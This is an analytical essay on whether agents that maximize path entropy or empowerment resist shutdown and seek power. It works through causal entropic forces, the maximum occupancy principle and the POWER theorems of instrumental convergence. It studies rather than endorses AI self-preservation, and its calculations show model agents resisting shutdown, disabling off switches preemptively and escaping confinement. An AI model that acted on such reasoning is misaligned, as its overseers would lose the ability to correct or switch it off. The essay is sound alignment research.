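# Whether maximizing future path entropy implies shutdown avoidance and power-seeking

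## What it means to maximize the entropy of future paths

Several theories in physics, neuroscience and machine learning propose that intelligent behavior comes from keeping many different futures open. Such an agent, whether an animal or a machine, moves toward situations from which many different things could still happen, and has no fixed goal such as food or points in a game. Researchers measure this variety with the entropy of future paths, where a path is a sequence of states and actions that an agent and its surroundings could go through from now on. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes one version of this quantity as the diversity of future options available to an agent.

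Shutdown, confinement and running out of resources all remove future paths. An agent that maximizes path entropy therefore seems bound to avoid all three, even when the people in charge of it try to shut it down. Whether it must do so depends on exactly what it maximizes, and the main proposals differ on that.

### Path entropy in a small tree

Suppose an agent will make two choices in a row, each between left and right, and nothing else in its world varies. Four paths lie ahead: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. If the agent flips a fair coin each time, every path has probability 1/4. To get the entropy, multiply the probability p of each path by the natural logarithm of p, add up the results and reverse the sign:

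H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy of the four paths is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. In general, N equally likely paths have entropy ln N, so a future with only one possible path has zero entropy, and doubling the number of paths always adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Path entropy depends on how evenly probability is spread across the paths, as well as on how many paths there are. If the agent goes left-left 70% of the time and takes each of the other paths 10% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.94 nats, although the same four paths are open. If it always goes left-left, the entropy is zero. Path entropy thus counts an option only to the extent that the agent is likely to take it, so "keeping options open" is a slightly misleading summary.

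If part of the tree is now blocked, so that going right leads into a corridor with a single continuation, three paths remain. A fair coin at the first step gives them probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, with an entropy of 1.04 nats. If the agent instead goes left two times in three, each path has probability 1/3 and the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 3 = 1.10 nats. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) gives the general rule that, in any branching tree, entropy is highest when all complete paths are equally probable. The agent still enters the corridor a third of the time, because the path through it also adds to the variety.

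The total is also the sum of the contributions from each step. In the blocked tree, the first choice contributes 0.64 nats. The second contributes ln 2 nats in the two cases out of three when there is a choice, or 0.46 nats on average, so the sum is again 1.10 nats. This additivity makes path entropy practical to use over long futures, which have too many paths to list.

### Causal entropic forces

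*Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) formulates the idea as a physical force, based on the entropic forces of thermodynamics. A stretched polymer chain contracts because a crumpled chain has far more possible arrangements than a straight one. The force equals the temperature times the entropy gradient, which is how steeply entropy rises with position. The paper keeps this formula but uses the entropy of paths through time instead of the entropy of arrangements at one instant.

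Their procedure is to take every path of duration τ (the horizon) that the system could follow from its present state x(0). The causal path entropy of that present state, written X, is

S(X, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

This is the sum from the tree again, with an integral over continuous paths in place of the sum over four. The factor k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into physical units. The causal entropic force at the present state X₀ is then

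F(X₀, τ) = T ∇S(X, τ), evaluated at X = X₀

The gradient ∇S points in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest. The only two free parameters are T and τ. The "causal path temperature" T sets the strength of the force and is not a physical temperature, while τ sets how far into the future the paths extend.

In the version Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated, a heat reservoir gives the system small random kicks at regular intervals. The force is an average over the possible first kicks, with each kick weighted by the diversity of the long-term paths it makes reachable. They measure this diversity over the whole system, including objects on which the force does not act directly. Under this force, a particle in a box drifts toward the center, the point farthest from the walls. Interesting behavior appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's internal energies and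 the time horizon was longer than the system's characteristic time, such as the time a hanging pole needs to swing through half a circle.

Wissner-Gross and Freer list three limits in which the force vanishes:

- The dynamics are translationally symmetric, so that the future looks the same from every position. Path entropy is then flat and has no gradient. Something, such as a wall, has to make one place differ from another.
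- The horizon τ shrinks to zero, which leaves the paths no time to diverge.
- The system and its environment are fully deterministic. Exactly one path then follows from each state, and there is no spread to measure.

The last limit is surprising for a theory of intelligence, because the whole effect comes from noise, which an engineer would normally try to suppress. In a perfectly predictable world, the force would be zero everywhere, however many alternatives an agent had in principle.

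Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the force is zero in many more cases than this. Kappen wrote the path entropy as a sum over discrete time steps, as in the tree, and considered random kicks that have the same strength in every state. Each step then adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system is, so the total doesn't depend on the starting point and its gradient is zero. Kappen said this applies to the particle in the box and the balancing pole, but perhaps not to the more complicated simulations, in which an observer might see only part of the system. The objection is serious, and answering it requires looking closely at how the model treats walls.

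### The maximum occupancy principle

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) presents the maximum occupancy principle (MOP), under which an agent acts to maximize the entropy of its future actions and states and has no other reward. Food matters to such an agent only because it provides the energy to keep moving.

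They model the situation as a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. In state s the agent picks action a with probability π(a|s), and the full set of these probabilities is its policy. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a), which depends only on the present state and the action. The value of state s under a policy is the expected discounted sum

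V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [ α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ) ], over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The action entropy H(A|s) measures how varied the agent's choices are in state s. The state entropy H(S′|s,a) measures how unpredictable the results of those choices are. The weights α > 0 and β ≥ 0 set how much each counts. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future entropy counts. At γ = 0.99, a nat of entropy a hundred steps away counts 0.37 times as much as a nat now.

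Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derived entropy from three conditions. A measure of "occupancy" should reward rare paths more than common ones, change smoothly with probability, and add up over successive steps. They proved that only −k ln p, with k positive, meets these conditions, and its average is the entropy. The proof settles how to measure occupancy for anyone who accepts the conditions, but it does not show that agents do, or should, pursue occupancy.

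Since entropy adds up over steps, the value of a state equals the entropy produced now plus γ times the average value of what comes next. Choosing the best possible policy at every step gives an equation that refers to itself:

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp{ [ β H(S′|s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ] / α }

Here the outer sum runs over the available actions and the inner one over the possible next states. The best policy is

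π(a|s) = exp{ [ β H(S′|s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ] / α } / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the outer sum from the value equation and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved that these equations have exactly one solution, that it is the true maximum, and that repeated substitution reaches it from any starting guess.

The blocked tree illustrates the equations. With α = 1, β = 0 and no discounting, which two steps don't require, the open branch is worth ln 2 at the second step and the corridor is worth ln 1 = 0. The value at the first step is ln(2 + 1) = ln 3, and the agent goes left with probability 2/3, the same probability as when all paths were made equally likely. With γ = 0.9, the probability of going left drops slightly, to 0.65, because the later choice counts for less.

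An action's probability thus grows exponentially with the bracketed term in the formula. With α = 1, an action is 2.7 times as likely as another if its term is one nat higher, and 148 times as likely if it is five nats higher. Every available action has a nonzero probability, though it may be tiny. Multiplying α and β by the same number rescales all the values but doesn't change behavior, since the policy depends only on the ratio β/α.

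That ratio determines whether the agent values randomness in the outcomes of its actions as well as in its choice of actions. Suppose one action leads to either of two states with equal probability, another leads to a single known state, and the same possibilities follow from all three states. The agent takes the random action twice as often as the other when α = β = 1, but takes both equally often when β = 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use α = 1 and β = 0 in their simulations unless they indicate otherwise, so most of their results concern action entropy alone.

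Maximizing path entropy also does not by itself make an agent try to learn about its environment. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a five-state example in which one action at the start reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. With equal weights on action and state entropy, under every optimal MOP policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, the agent learns that fact with probability just 1/3.

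An absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave, is the usual model of death or permanent shutdown. The only action there is "stay", so the action entropy is ln 1 = 0, and the result of staying is certain, so the state entropy is also zero. The value equation reduces to V = γV, and because γ is less than 1, V must be zero. Entropies here are never negative, so no state can have a lower value. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends MOP to agents that must act on beliefs because they cannot observe everything relevant. There too, "stay" is the only action once the agent's energy reaches zero, and the paper fixes the value of every such state at zero.

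### Where the path probabilities come from

The two proposals differ mainly in where the probabilities come from. Wissner-Gross and Freer take them from given random dynamics. They calculate the path entropy of a position from where noise would carry the system, ignoring any later steering by the force. In MOP, the probabilities depend on a policy that the agent optimizes, and the value of a state assumes that the agent will follow the optimized policy from then on.

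Causal path entropy and MOP can therefore rank the same situation differently. On a narrow ledge with a pit on one side and a large open room at the far end, random wandering mostly ends in the pit, so the ledge's causal path entropy may be low. A far-sighted MOP agent will walk carefully to the room, so it may value the ledge almost as much as the room itself. The two also differ under determinism, which eliminates the causal entropic force but in MOP removes only the state entropy, leaving the agent's choices as varied as before.

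A related quantity, empowerment, is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about its later observations or states. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) stresses that empowerment covers only the diversity an agent can actively generate, not the passive spreading caused by noise. Empowerment also concerns what the agent could do, while MOP rewards variety that the agent actually displays. The same paper includes a variant of causal entropic forces, in which a single action perturbs the system at the start of each path, within a generalized form of empowerment.

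### Shutdown, power-seeking and corrigibility

Shutdown here means that people stop an agent from acting, permanently unless stated otherwise. Power-seeking means choosing actions that leave the agent able to achieve a wider range of goals. The term covers charging a battery as well as seizing a data center, so power-seeking is not necessarily dangerous. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off without resisting, manipulating the people in charge or disabling their means of control. An agent that deceives its operators into leaving it running is not corrigible, even if it never touches its off switch.

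Researchers disagree about what path entropy implies for shutdown, and there are three main views. The most direct is that the objective itself leads an agent to resist shutdown. An absorbing state has the lowest possible value, so an MOP agent needs no further goal to avoid it. Work on empowerment makes a similar claim. *Empowerment* (2013) equates vanishing empowerment with the agent's death and attributes to the principle "a natural drive for death aversion". Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an idealized universal agent seeks power as a direct consequence of maximizing empowerment, and not only as a strategy for securing later reward.

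On the second view, the entropy objective is one case of a general tendency. The thesis of instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) is the best-known attempt to turn this thesis into theorems. If the thesis is right, an agent that maximizes path entropy resists shutdown for much the same reason as an agent with almost any other goal.

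The third view is that neither argument establishes dangerous power-seeking without further assumptions, such as how far ahead the agent plans, which actions it has, and how its model represents being off. Kiefer (2025) addresses the last assumption in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, arguing that the survival drive of MOP agents depends on modeling death as a state of zero entropy. In a more realistic physical model, death breaks down the boundary between the agent and its environment, which raises entropy. An MOP agent should then be attracted to death, unless its model already separates the agent from the rest of the world.

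## The case that resisting shutdown is built into the objective

An agent with a goal, such as delivering a parcel, has a reason to stay on until it finishes. An agent that maximizes path entropy has a more direct reason, because it values a wide spread of possible futures and has only one once it is off for good. Several researchers who developed these theories drew this conclusion themselves.

### Control before intelligence

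Wissner-Gross made the strongest version of the claim in a 2013 interview, io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*. He suggested that intelligence may emerge from the effort to take control of the world, or more exactly of "all possible futures", rather than coming first, as it does in the usual science-fiction story. He said his theory predicts that AIs "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", meaning confined so that they can't act on the outside world. He also suggested redefining artificial general intelligence as the physical effect of a process that tries to avoid being boxed. In a TEDx talk later that year, he said that "intelligence doesn't like to get trapped" (Amara's transcript, *Intelligence*).

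If he is right, engineers can't remove the drive for control and keep the intelligence, because the drive produces the intelligence. But the evidence for this is thin. Wissner-Gross and Freer wrote software called Entropica that balanced a pole and used one object to free another without a programmed goal. This shows that an entropic force can produce behavior that looks intelligent. The claim about boxing depends on the much stronger claim that intelligence in general comes from such a force.

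One of his supporting examples also fits the theory badly. He told io9 that the best Go programs choose the move that preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins. Such a program counts only the futures in which it wins, so it has a goal, and it will give up any number of losing futures to reach it. He offered no experiment on boxing beyond an anecdote about a simulated pogo stick.

He was more cautious when asked whether such a superintelligence would be friendly to people, saying that there was no universal answer yet. In one of his simulations, cooperation emerged because it opened up more future paths than competition did, so an agent might avoid confinement by working with people instead of against them. He also thought it conceivable that an AI able to rewrite its own code would keep getting better at maximizing its future possibilities, in which case an early correction by its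 developers might not last. He gave no derivation for this.

### Survival and power without a further goal

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about survival more carefully. They find a "survival instinct" in MOP even though its objective has no separate term for survival, and the agent will give up short-term variety to avoid death. In one of their examples, the agent gives almost no weight to an action that leads to a state with many further actions, because all of those actions end in an absorbing state.

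Mylonas and Moreno-Bote simulated an MOP agent alongside one based on active inference, a theory in which agents seek outcomes they were built to prefer while reducing their uncertainty. To make the active inference agent avoid starvation, they had to assign a low preference to having no energy. The MOP agent avoided running out of energy without being given any preferences. They describe this cautiously as behavior that "resembles survival-driven action selection". The result still depends on their choice to model an agent without energy as able to do only one thing.

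Hayashi and Takahashi argue similarly that a drive to keep options open can lead directly to power-seeking, but they use empowerment instead of path entropy. They imagine an agent choosing between two regions that yield the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. An agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, but one that seeks empowerment prefers the region where it has more control. They warn that this applies even to an AI with an apparently benign purpose, such as an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity.

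An MOP agent would make the same choice. Suppose the first region offers four equally good actions at every step forever and the second offers two. An agent that counts only action entropy and has a discount factor of 0.9 chooses the first region 512 times out of 513.

The example is convincing for any agent that already has the drive. Hayashi and Takahashi also argue that a highly capable reward-maximizer would have it, but I think their argument for this is missing a step.

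The paper starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes reward in any computable environment, and from Self-AIXI, a version that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. It splits an approximate measure of empowerment into two terms. The first reflects how closely the agent's predictions of its own behavior match the optimal policy, and the second is the empowerment of its situation. As the agent learns, the first term reaches its maximum, and the paper concludes that the agent maximizes empowerment. But the second term need not rise, because an agent could predict itself perfectly while in a state with very little empowerment, if that is where the reward is. The paper therefore gives stronger support to the claim that empowerment-seeking agents seek power than to the claim that all highly capable agents seek empowerment. It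 is also purely theoretical and assumes unlimited computation.

### The argument, premise by premise

For path entropy, the whole argument can be set out as follows.

1. The agent favors actions that lead to higher path entropy, counted over a long future.
2. Permanent shutdown leaves the agent with one possible path, which has zero entropy.
3. An agent that stays on will have a choice of actions at some later steps, so its path entropy is above zero.
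4. So the agent favors staying on over permanent shutdown.
5. Acting uses up resources such as energy or money, and an agent that has run out of them can only do nothing.
6. So the agent favors actions that secure the resources it needs to keep acting.
7. Confinement takes away some of the agent's possible actions and gives it no new ones.
8. Taking away possible actions lowers path entropy.
9. So the agent favors actions that prevent or end its confinement.

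The case that the objective implies resisting shutdown rests on an asymmetry also found in Wissner-Gross's pole-balancing example. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) explains that keeping the pole upright preserves every future that starts from there, including those in which the cart later lets the pole fall. Letting it fall removes most of them. Similarly, an agent that stays on today can still be shut down tomorrow, but permanent shutdown rules out ever running again.

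The argument that the agent would seek resources requires it to give up options now to gain more later. Wissner-Gross gave two examples in his talk. A traveler goes through a tunnel, where there is only one way forward, to reach the many places beyond it. An investor ties up money for a while to have more of it later. Both look like goal-seeking, and he argued that goals arise this way. Premises 5 and 6 establish only that the agent would seek enough resources to keep acting, not how much more it would seek.

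For confinement, premise 8 is a theorem within MOP. While proving that their solution is the true maximum, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues showed that removing available actions, from any set of states, never raises the value of any state and nearly always lowers it. Each available action adds a positive amount to the sum inside the value equation, so losing any action the agent might have reached lowers the value at least slightly. The loss may be tiny, and an agent would hardly resist losing one action out of a thousand. Shutdown is the extreme case because it removes every choice at once.

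### A choice between complying and resisting

A small calculation with the MOP equations illustrates how strong the preference for staying on can be. Suppose an agent has k equally good actions at every step while it is on, and one action when it is off. None of the k actions affects what it can do later. The agent counts only action entropy (α = 1, β = 0).

Every step looks the same to the agent while it is on, so the value equation becomes

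V(on) = ln k + γ V(on)

which gives

V(on) = ln k / (1 − γ)

Being off has a value of zero. With four actions, being on has a value of 2.8 nats at γ = 0.5, 13.9 nats at γ = 0.9 and 139 nats at γ = 0.99. These are the highest values possible for an agent that never has more than four actions, so being on is the best situation available to it and being off is the worst.

Now the people in charge ask the agent to shut down for good. For this one step it has two actions, one that complies and one that resists, and resisting always works. The MOP policy weights each action by the exponential of the discounted value of what follows. Complying leads to a value of zero, so its weight is exp(0) = 1. Resisting has the weight

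exp{ γ ln k / (1 − γ) } = k^(γ/(1−γ))

The agent therefore complies with probability

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + k^(γ/(1−γ)))

With four actions, the chance of compliance is 20% at γ = 0.5 and about 4 in a million at γ = 0.9. The table covers other cases.

| Actions per step while on | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 513 | 1 in 6 × 10²⁹ |
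| 4 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 262,145 | 1 in 4 × 10⁵⁹ |
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10⁹⁹ |

The exponent γ/(1−γ) acts as a number of future steps, which is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, an agent with four actions has 4⁹ = 262,144 possible paths over nine steps if it stays on, and one if it shuts down. It behaves as if it picked one of these 262,145 paths at random. The same rule applied in the small tree, where entropy was highest when all complete paths were equally likely.

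The chance of compliance depends far more on foresight than on the number of actions. Increasing the number of actions from four to ten at γ = 0.5 cuts the chance by about half, while increasing γ from 0.5 to 0.9 with four actions cuts it by a factor of more than 50,000. An agent that didn't look ahead at all (γ = 0) would comply half the time.

Reducing the weight α on entropy wouldn't help, since rescaling all the values doesn't change an MOP agent's behavior.

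### When resisting is costly, risky or early

Resisting shutdown might leave the agent with fewer options, for example because it has to hide or move to a slower computer. If it keeps only m of its k actions afterward, m replaces k in the formula. An agent that drops from four actions to two still complies only once in 513 times at γ = 0.9. The preference for resisting disappears only when m = 1. In that case, the agent can avoid shutdown only by repeating a single action forever, and it is indifferent because that future has the same path entropy as being off.

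A temporary loss of choices matters less to an agent that discounts the future less. If resisting shutdown leaves the agent with no choices for ten steps and then restores all four actions, it complies 1.3% of the time at a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

The agent can favor resistance even when it will probably fail. If resistance works with probability p and otherwise ends in the same permanent shutdown, the exponent in the formula becomes pγ/(1−γ). With four actions, γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of success, the agent still resists 78% of the time. Failure leaves it no worse off than compliance. Because no state has a value below zero, the people in charge can't deter the agent by threatening it with something worse than being off.

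The same reasoning applies before anyone asks the agent to shut down. Suppose that at each step there is a 1% chance that people will switch the agent off permanently, and that the agent gets one opportunity to disable the switch instead of taking one of its four ordinary actions. At γ = 0.9, it disables the switch 44% of the time, compared with 20% if it chose among the five actions at random. At γ = 0.99, disabling the switch is about 10³⁰ times as likely as any one of the ordinary actions. The constant 1% risk only slightly reduces the value of the future for the short-sighted agent (γ = 0.9), but halves it for the far-sighted one (γ = 0.99). This is the worrying case for corrigibility, because the agent removes people's means of control before any open conflict.

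A switch that only the agent can press is just another action. At γ = 0.5, an agent with four other actions presses it with probability 5.6% at each step. At γ = 0.9, the agent would press it about once in a million steps. Having the switch slightly raises the agent's value, from 2.77 to 2.89 nats at γ = 0.5, because it adds an option, so the agent has no incentive to remove the switch as long as nobody else can use it.

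### Why survival matters to such an agent

In most arguments about shutdown, staying on is a means to some other goal. A delivery robot that resists shutdown does so to deliver its parcel. Once it has delivered the parcel, it is indifferent between being on and off, unless it has another task.

An MOP agent never reaches that point. In the calculation above, being on is worth ln k / (1 − γ) at the first step and the same at the millionth. The agent values continuing to act in varied ways for its own sake, so it has no task whose completion would make it willing to stop, and no particular goal that its developers could correct to remove the problem.

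Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that "surviving is only preferred because it is needed" to keep visiting new paths. In that sense survival is still a means, although only a surviving agent can pursue the end it serves. The indifference of an agent with a single action left also shows that survival is a means.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared two agents that each moved a cart with a pole hinged to it. A run ended if the cart hit the border or the pole tilted more than 36 degrees. One agent received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, and it kept the pole nearly upright, as far as possible from the end states. The other, the MOP agent, swung the pole from side to side through a wide range of angles, which the researchers call dancing. It also avoided the end states, but it accepted some risk for variety. An entropy-seeking agent would therefore resist shutdown strongly, but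 it would not always choose the safest way to stay on.

### Assumptions behind the calculation

The result follows from the equations, so any disagreement has to be about the assumptions. The main ones are these:

- Being off is an absorbing state, and nothing that happens afterward counts. Kiefer objects to exactly this treatment of death.
- The boundary between the agent and its surroundings is fixed. The agent counts its own actions, and neither the later behavior of its surroundings nor the choices open to other people add to its total.
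- The agent's model includes shutdown and predicts it correctly. An agent that doesn't know that an action leads to shutdown has no reason to avoid it.
- The agent has some way to resist, and it has one action for complying and one for resisting. A system with no influence over its off switch would have the same preference but couldn't act on it.
- Different actions count as different even if they have the same effect. Four buttons that all do nothing would give the agent as much action entropy as four useful tools.
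- Entropy counts in absolute terms, so a state with many actions can score higher than a state with one. If the agent measured its variety against the most that each state allows, neither could score above zero.
- Staying on has no further consequences. The k actions remain available forever, they use up nothing, and people don't respond to the agent's resistance by restricting it later.
- The agent looks far ahead and follows the optimal policy exactly. Both the discount factor and the quality of its planning affect how strongly it resists.
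- Path entropy is the agent's only objective. Any other reward, such as one for following instructions, would add its own term to the comparison.

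## The case that most goals lead to the same behavior, and its critics

The shutdown calculation above concerns an agent that maximizes path entropy, which is an unusual objective. An older argument supports a similar conclusion about agents with almost any objective, even those that don't value open options for their own sake. If it is sound, replacing path entropy with a more ordinary goal wouldn't by itself make an agent easier to switch off.

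### From basic drives to a resource model

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, traces the argument to Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. Omohundro predicted that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, even though nobody had programmed it to. He called such drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 Nick Bostrom gave the thesis of instrumental convergence its standard form. He listed five things that help with a wide range of final goals: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

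Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so a system that plans ahead has an incentive to seek it, whatever the system's origin. He is answering the objection that AI systems lack the evolutionary history that may have led humans to seek power.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares offered an early formal version of this argument in 2016. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes their model as an environment divided into separate regions. The agent distributes resources among the regions, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many new resources the distribution yields. An agent that cares about only one region can still gain by taking resources from the others and spending them in the one it cares about. Tarsney objects that a model with such specific rules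 gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

### POWER as average success over many goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues looked for a result that didn't depend on any particular kind of resource. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, they use a Markov decision process, as MOP does, but attach a fixed reward to each state. A reward function is one complete assignment of rewards to states, and it plays the part of a goal. They measure how well an agent starting in state s could do, on average, over many reward functions R:

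POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest discounted total reward the agent could collect from s if R were its goal, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent does not control where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Their main example is a fork with three branches. One leads to a terminal state (their term for an absorbing state), which represents shutdown. The left branch leads to a pair of states, upper and lower. The agent can stay in the lower state or move to the upper one, but from the upper one it must return immediately. The right branch also leads to a pair, but the agent can stay in either state or move between them. Once the agent leaves the fork, it can never return.

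Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In the terminal state the agent gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. In the right pair the agent settles in the better state, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. In the left pair, an agent starting from the lower state averages 2/3 if that state is the better one. If the upper state is better, a far-sighted agent has to alternate between the two states, which averages 1/2. The two cases are equally likely, so the left pair's POWER is 7/12 when γ is near 1.

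POWER assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly and never makes a mistake. Turner and colleagues point out that this oddly gives everyone the power to win the lottery, since some policy picks the winning ticket. They also give a version of the measure for agents that know only some of the available policies.

### What "most goals" means

The POWER of a state depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all give reward only for being off, the terminal state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by permuting a reward function, which means exchanging its rewards among the states. They then count how many of the permuted versions favor each option.

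*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with a simplified game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 points to the three endings. Death is the best ending in two of them, and a fruit is the best in four. Most of the assignments therefore favor survival, simply because survival leads to more endings.

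The same reasoning applies at the fork. A reward function that gives 1 to both left states and 0 to everything else makes left better. Exchanging the rewards of the left pair with those of the right pair makes right better. This works for every reward function that favors left, because whatever the agent can do in the left pair has a counterpart in the right pair. No two functions become the same one after the exchange, so the functions that favor left can never outnumber those that favor right. They are sometimes outnumbered, because the agent can stay in either right state but in only one left state.

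"Most" here means that at least as many permutations favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one, so even an equal split satisfies the definition. The definition also counts every permutation equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others in practice, since developers try to specify good ones.

### Why average-reward agents avoid a terminal state

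The result about the fork holds at every discount factor, but it requires the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, and few realistic environments meet that condition. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a second result, for agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future. This average depends only on the agent's long-run pattern, such as the state where it settles or the cycle it repeats. Most reward functions favor the set of options that offers more of these patterns.

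It follows that, for any single state where an agent could stay forever, most reward functions make it better to end up elsewhere, as long as the agent has other states to stay in. A robot in a room, for example, probably won't idle forever on one particular spot, though it may well pass through it. But an agent can't pass through a terminal state, so it can avoid staying there only by never entering.

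Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", but they also state that their theorems don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner went further and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The theorems alone don't support that prediction, because they don't model how much power an agent would need or what gaining it would require.

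It is also not true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER, as Turner and colleagues show with a counterexample. An agent can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4 (the average of the best of three random rewards), or northeast, to a state with a POWER of 2/3 (the average of the best of two). Yet going north is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, and going northeast is optimal for the other 2/3. The northern state gives access to both of the possibilities that the northeastern one does and to a third, but going there is a detour unless the third is the best.

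### Agents that are not optimal

Real AI systems rarely find optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli therefore drop the assumption of optimality and require only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to death corresponds to n distinct settings that lead to survival, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death, and in the Pac-Man example n is 2.

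A procedure that always chooses death, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable. One that picks an ending at random meets the condition, because two of the three endings keep the player alive. Even this random procedure "tends to seek power" in the theorem's sense, so the theorem is partly about how many outcomes fall into each group, here survival and death, and it reveals little about an agent's motives.

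Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address a different weakness. Training rewards some behavior and discourages the rest, so developers aren't picking at random from all possible goals. They therefore consider only the goals that fit everything the agent did in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit equally well, and the agent may have learned either.

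Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a situation unlike any it met in training, where it can shut down or continue. Training does not constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so they can swap those rewards freely. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown once but can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly. A goal that favors shutdown must therefore assign it a higher reward than any of these repeatable states. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of any repeatable state gives a goal that favors staying on. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, or 91% when n is 10.

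The discount factor γ determines which states count. At γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can remain counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps, and at γ = 0.99 the limit rises to 459 steps. More foresight thus makes shutdown avoidance more common, as in the MOP calculation.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions. The agent has learned a goal, and every goal that fits its training is equally likely. Rewards are never negative, so the agent can't gain by shutting down to avoid losses. The agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. The assumption of equal likelihood matters most, because the 91% is a share of goals, and it is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each of them.

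### Why the theorems do not cover path entropy

All these results concern agents whose goal assigns fixed values to states or outcomes. Path entropy differs because an MOP agent gains more from an action the less likely it was to take it, so its gain depends on its own policy. Every reward function on states has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. A deterministic policy has no action entropy, so no reward function on states can make the MOP policy the only optimal one.

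Turner and Tadepalli's extension doesn't cover MOP either, because it requires settings that can be swapped to point an agent toward different outcomes, and MOP has no such settings. Even if a theorem did include path entropy among the possible objectives, a result about most objectives wouldn't show whether path entropy was an exception.

The case against path entropy has to come from its own equations, which makes it more direct. It needs no assumption about how goals are distributed, and it gives the probability that a particular agent complies. But it applies only to agents with this objective, whereas the theorems were meant to apply to agents whose goals nobody knows.

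### The same fork measured both ways

The fork can show how closely the two measures agree. We can find the path entropy of each branch by counting its paths. After shutdown there is always one path. In the right pair the agent has two choices at every step, so the number of paths doubles each time and reaches 1,024 after ten steps. In the left pair it has two choices in the lower state and one in the upper, so the number of paths follows the Fibonacci numbers (2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) and reaches 144 after ten steps. In the long run, the number of paths in the left pair grows at each step by a factor of the golden ratio, about 1.618, whose logarithm is 0.48.

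The table also compares what agents do at the fork. The fourth column is for agents that maximize average reward, with independent random rewards as before. The last column is for an MOP agent that counts only action entropy (α = 1, β = 0).

| Branch | POWER, γ near 1 | Path entropy per step (nats) | Share of random-reward agents choosing it | Chance that an MOP agent chooses it, γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
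| Terminal state | 1/2 | 0 | 24% | 0.2% |
| Left pair | 7/12 | 0.48 | 29% | 14% |
| Right pair | 2/3 | 0.69 | 47% | 85% |

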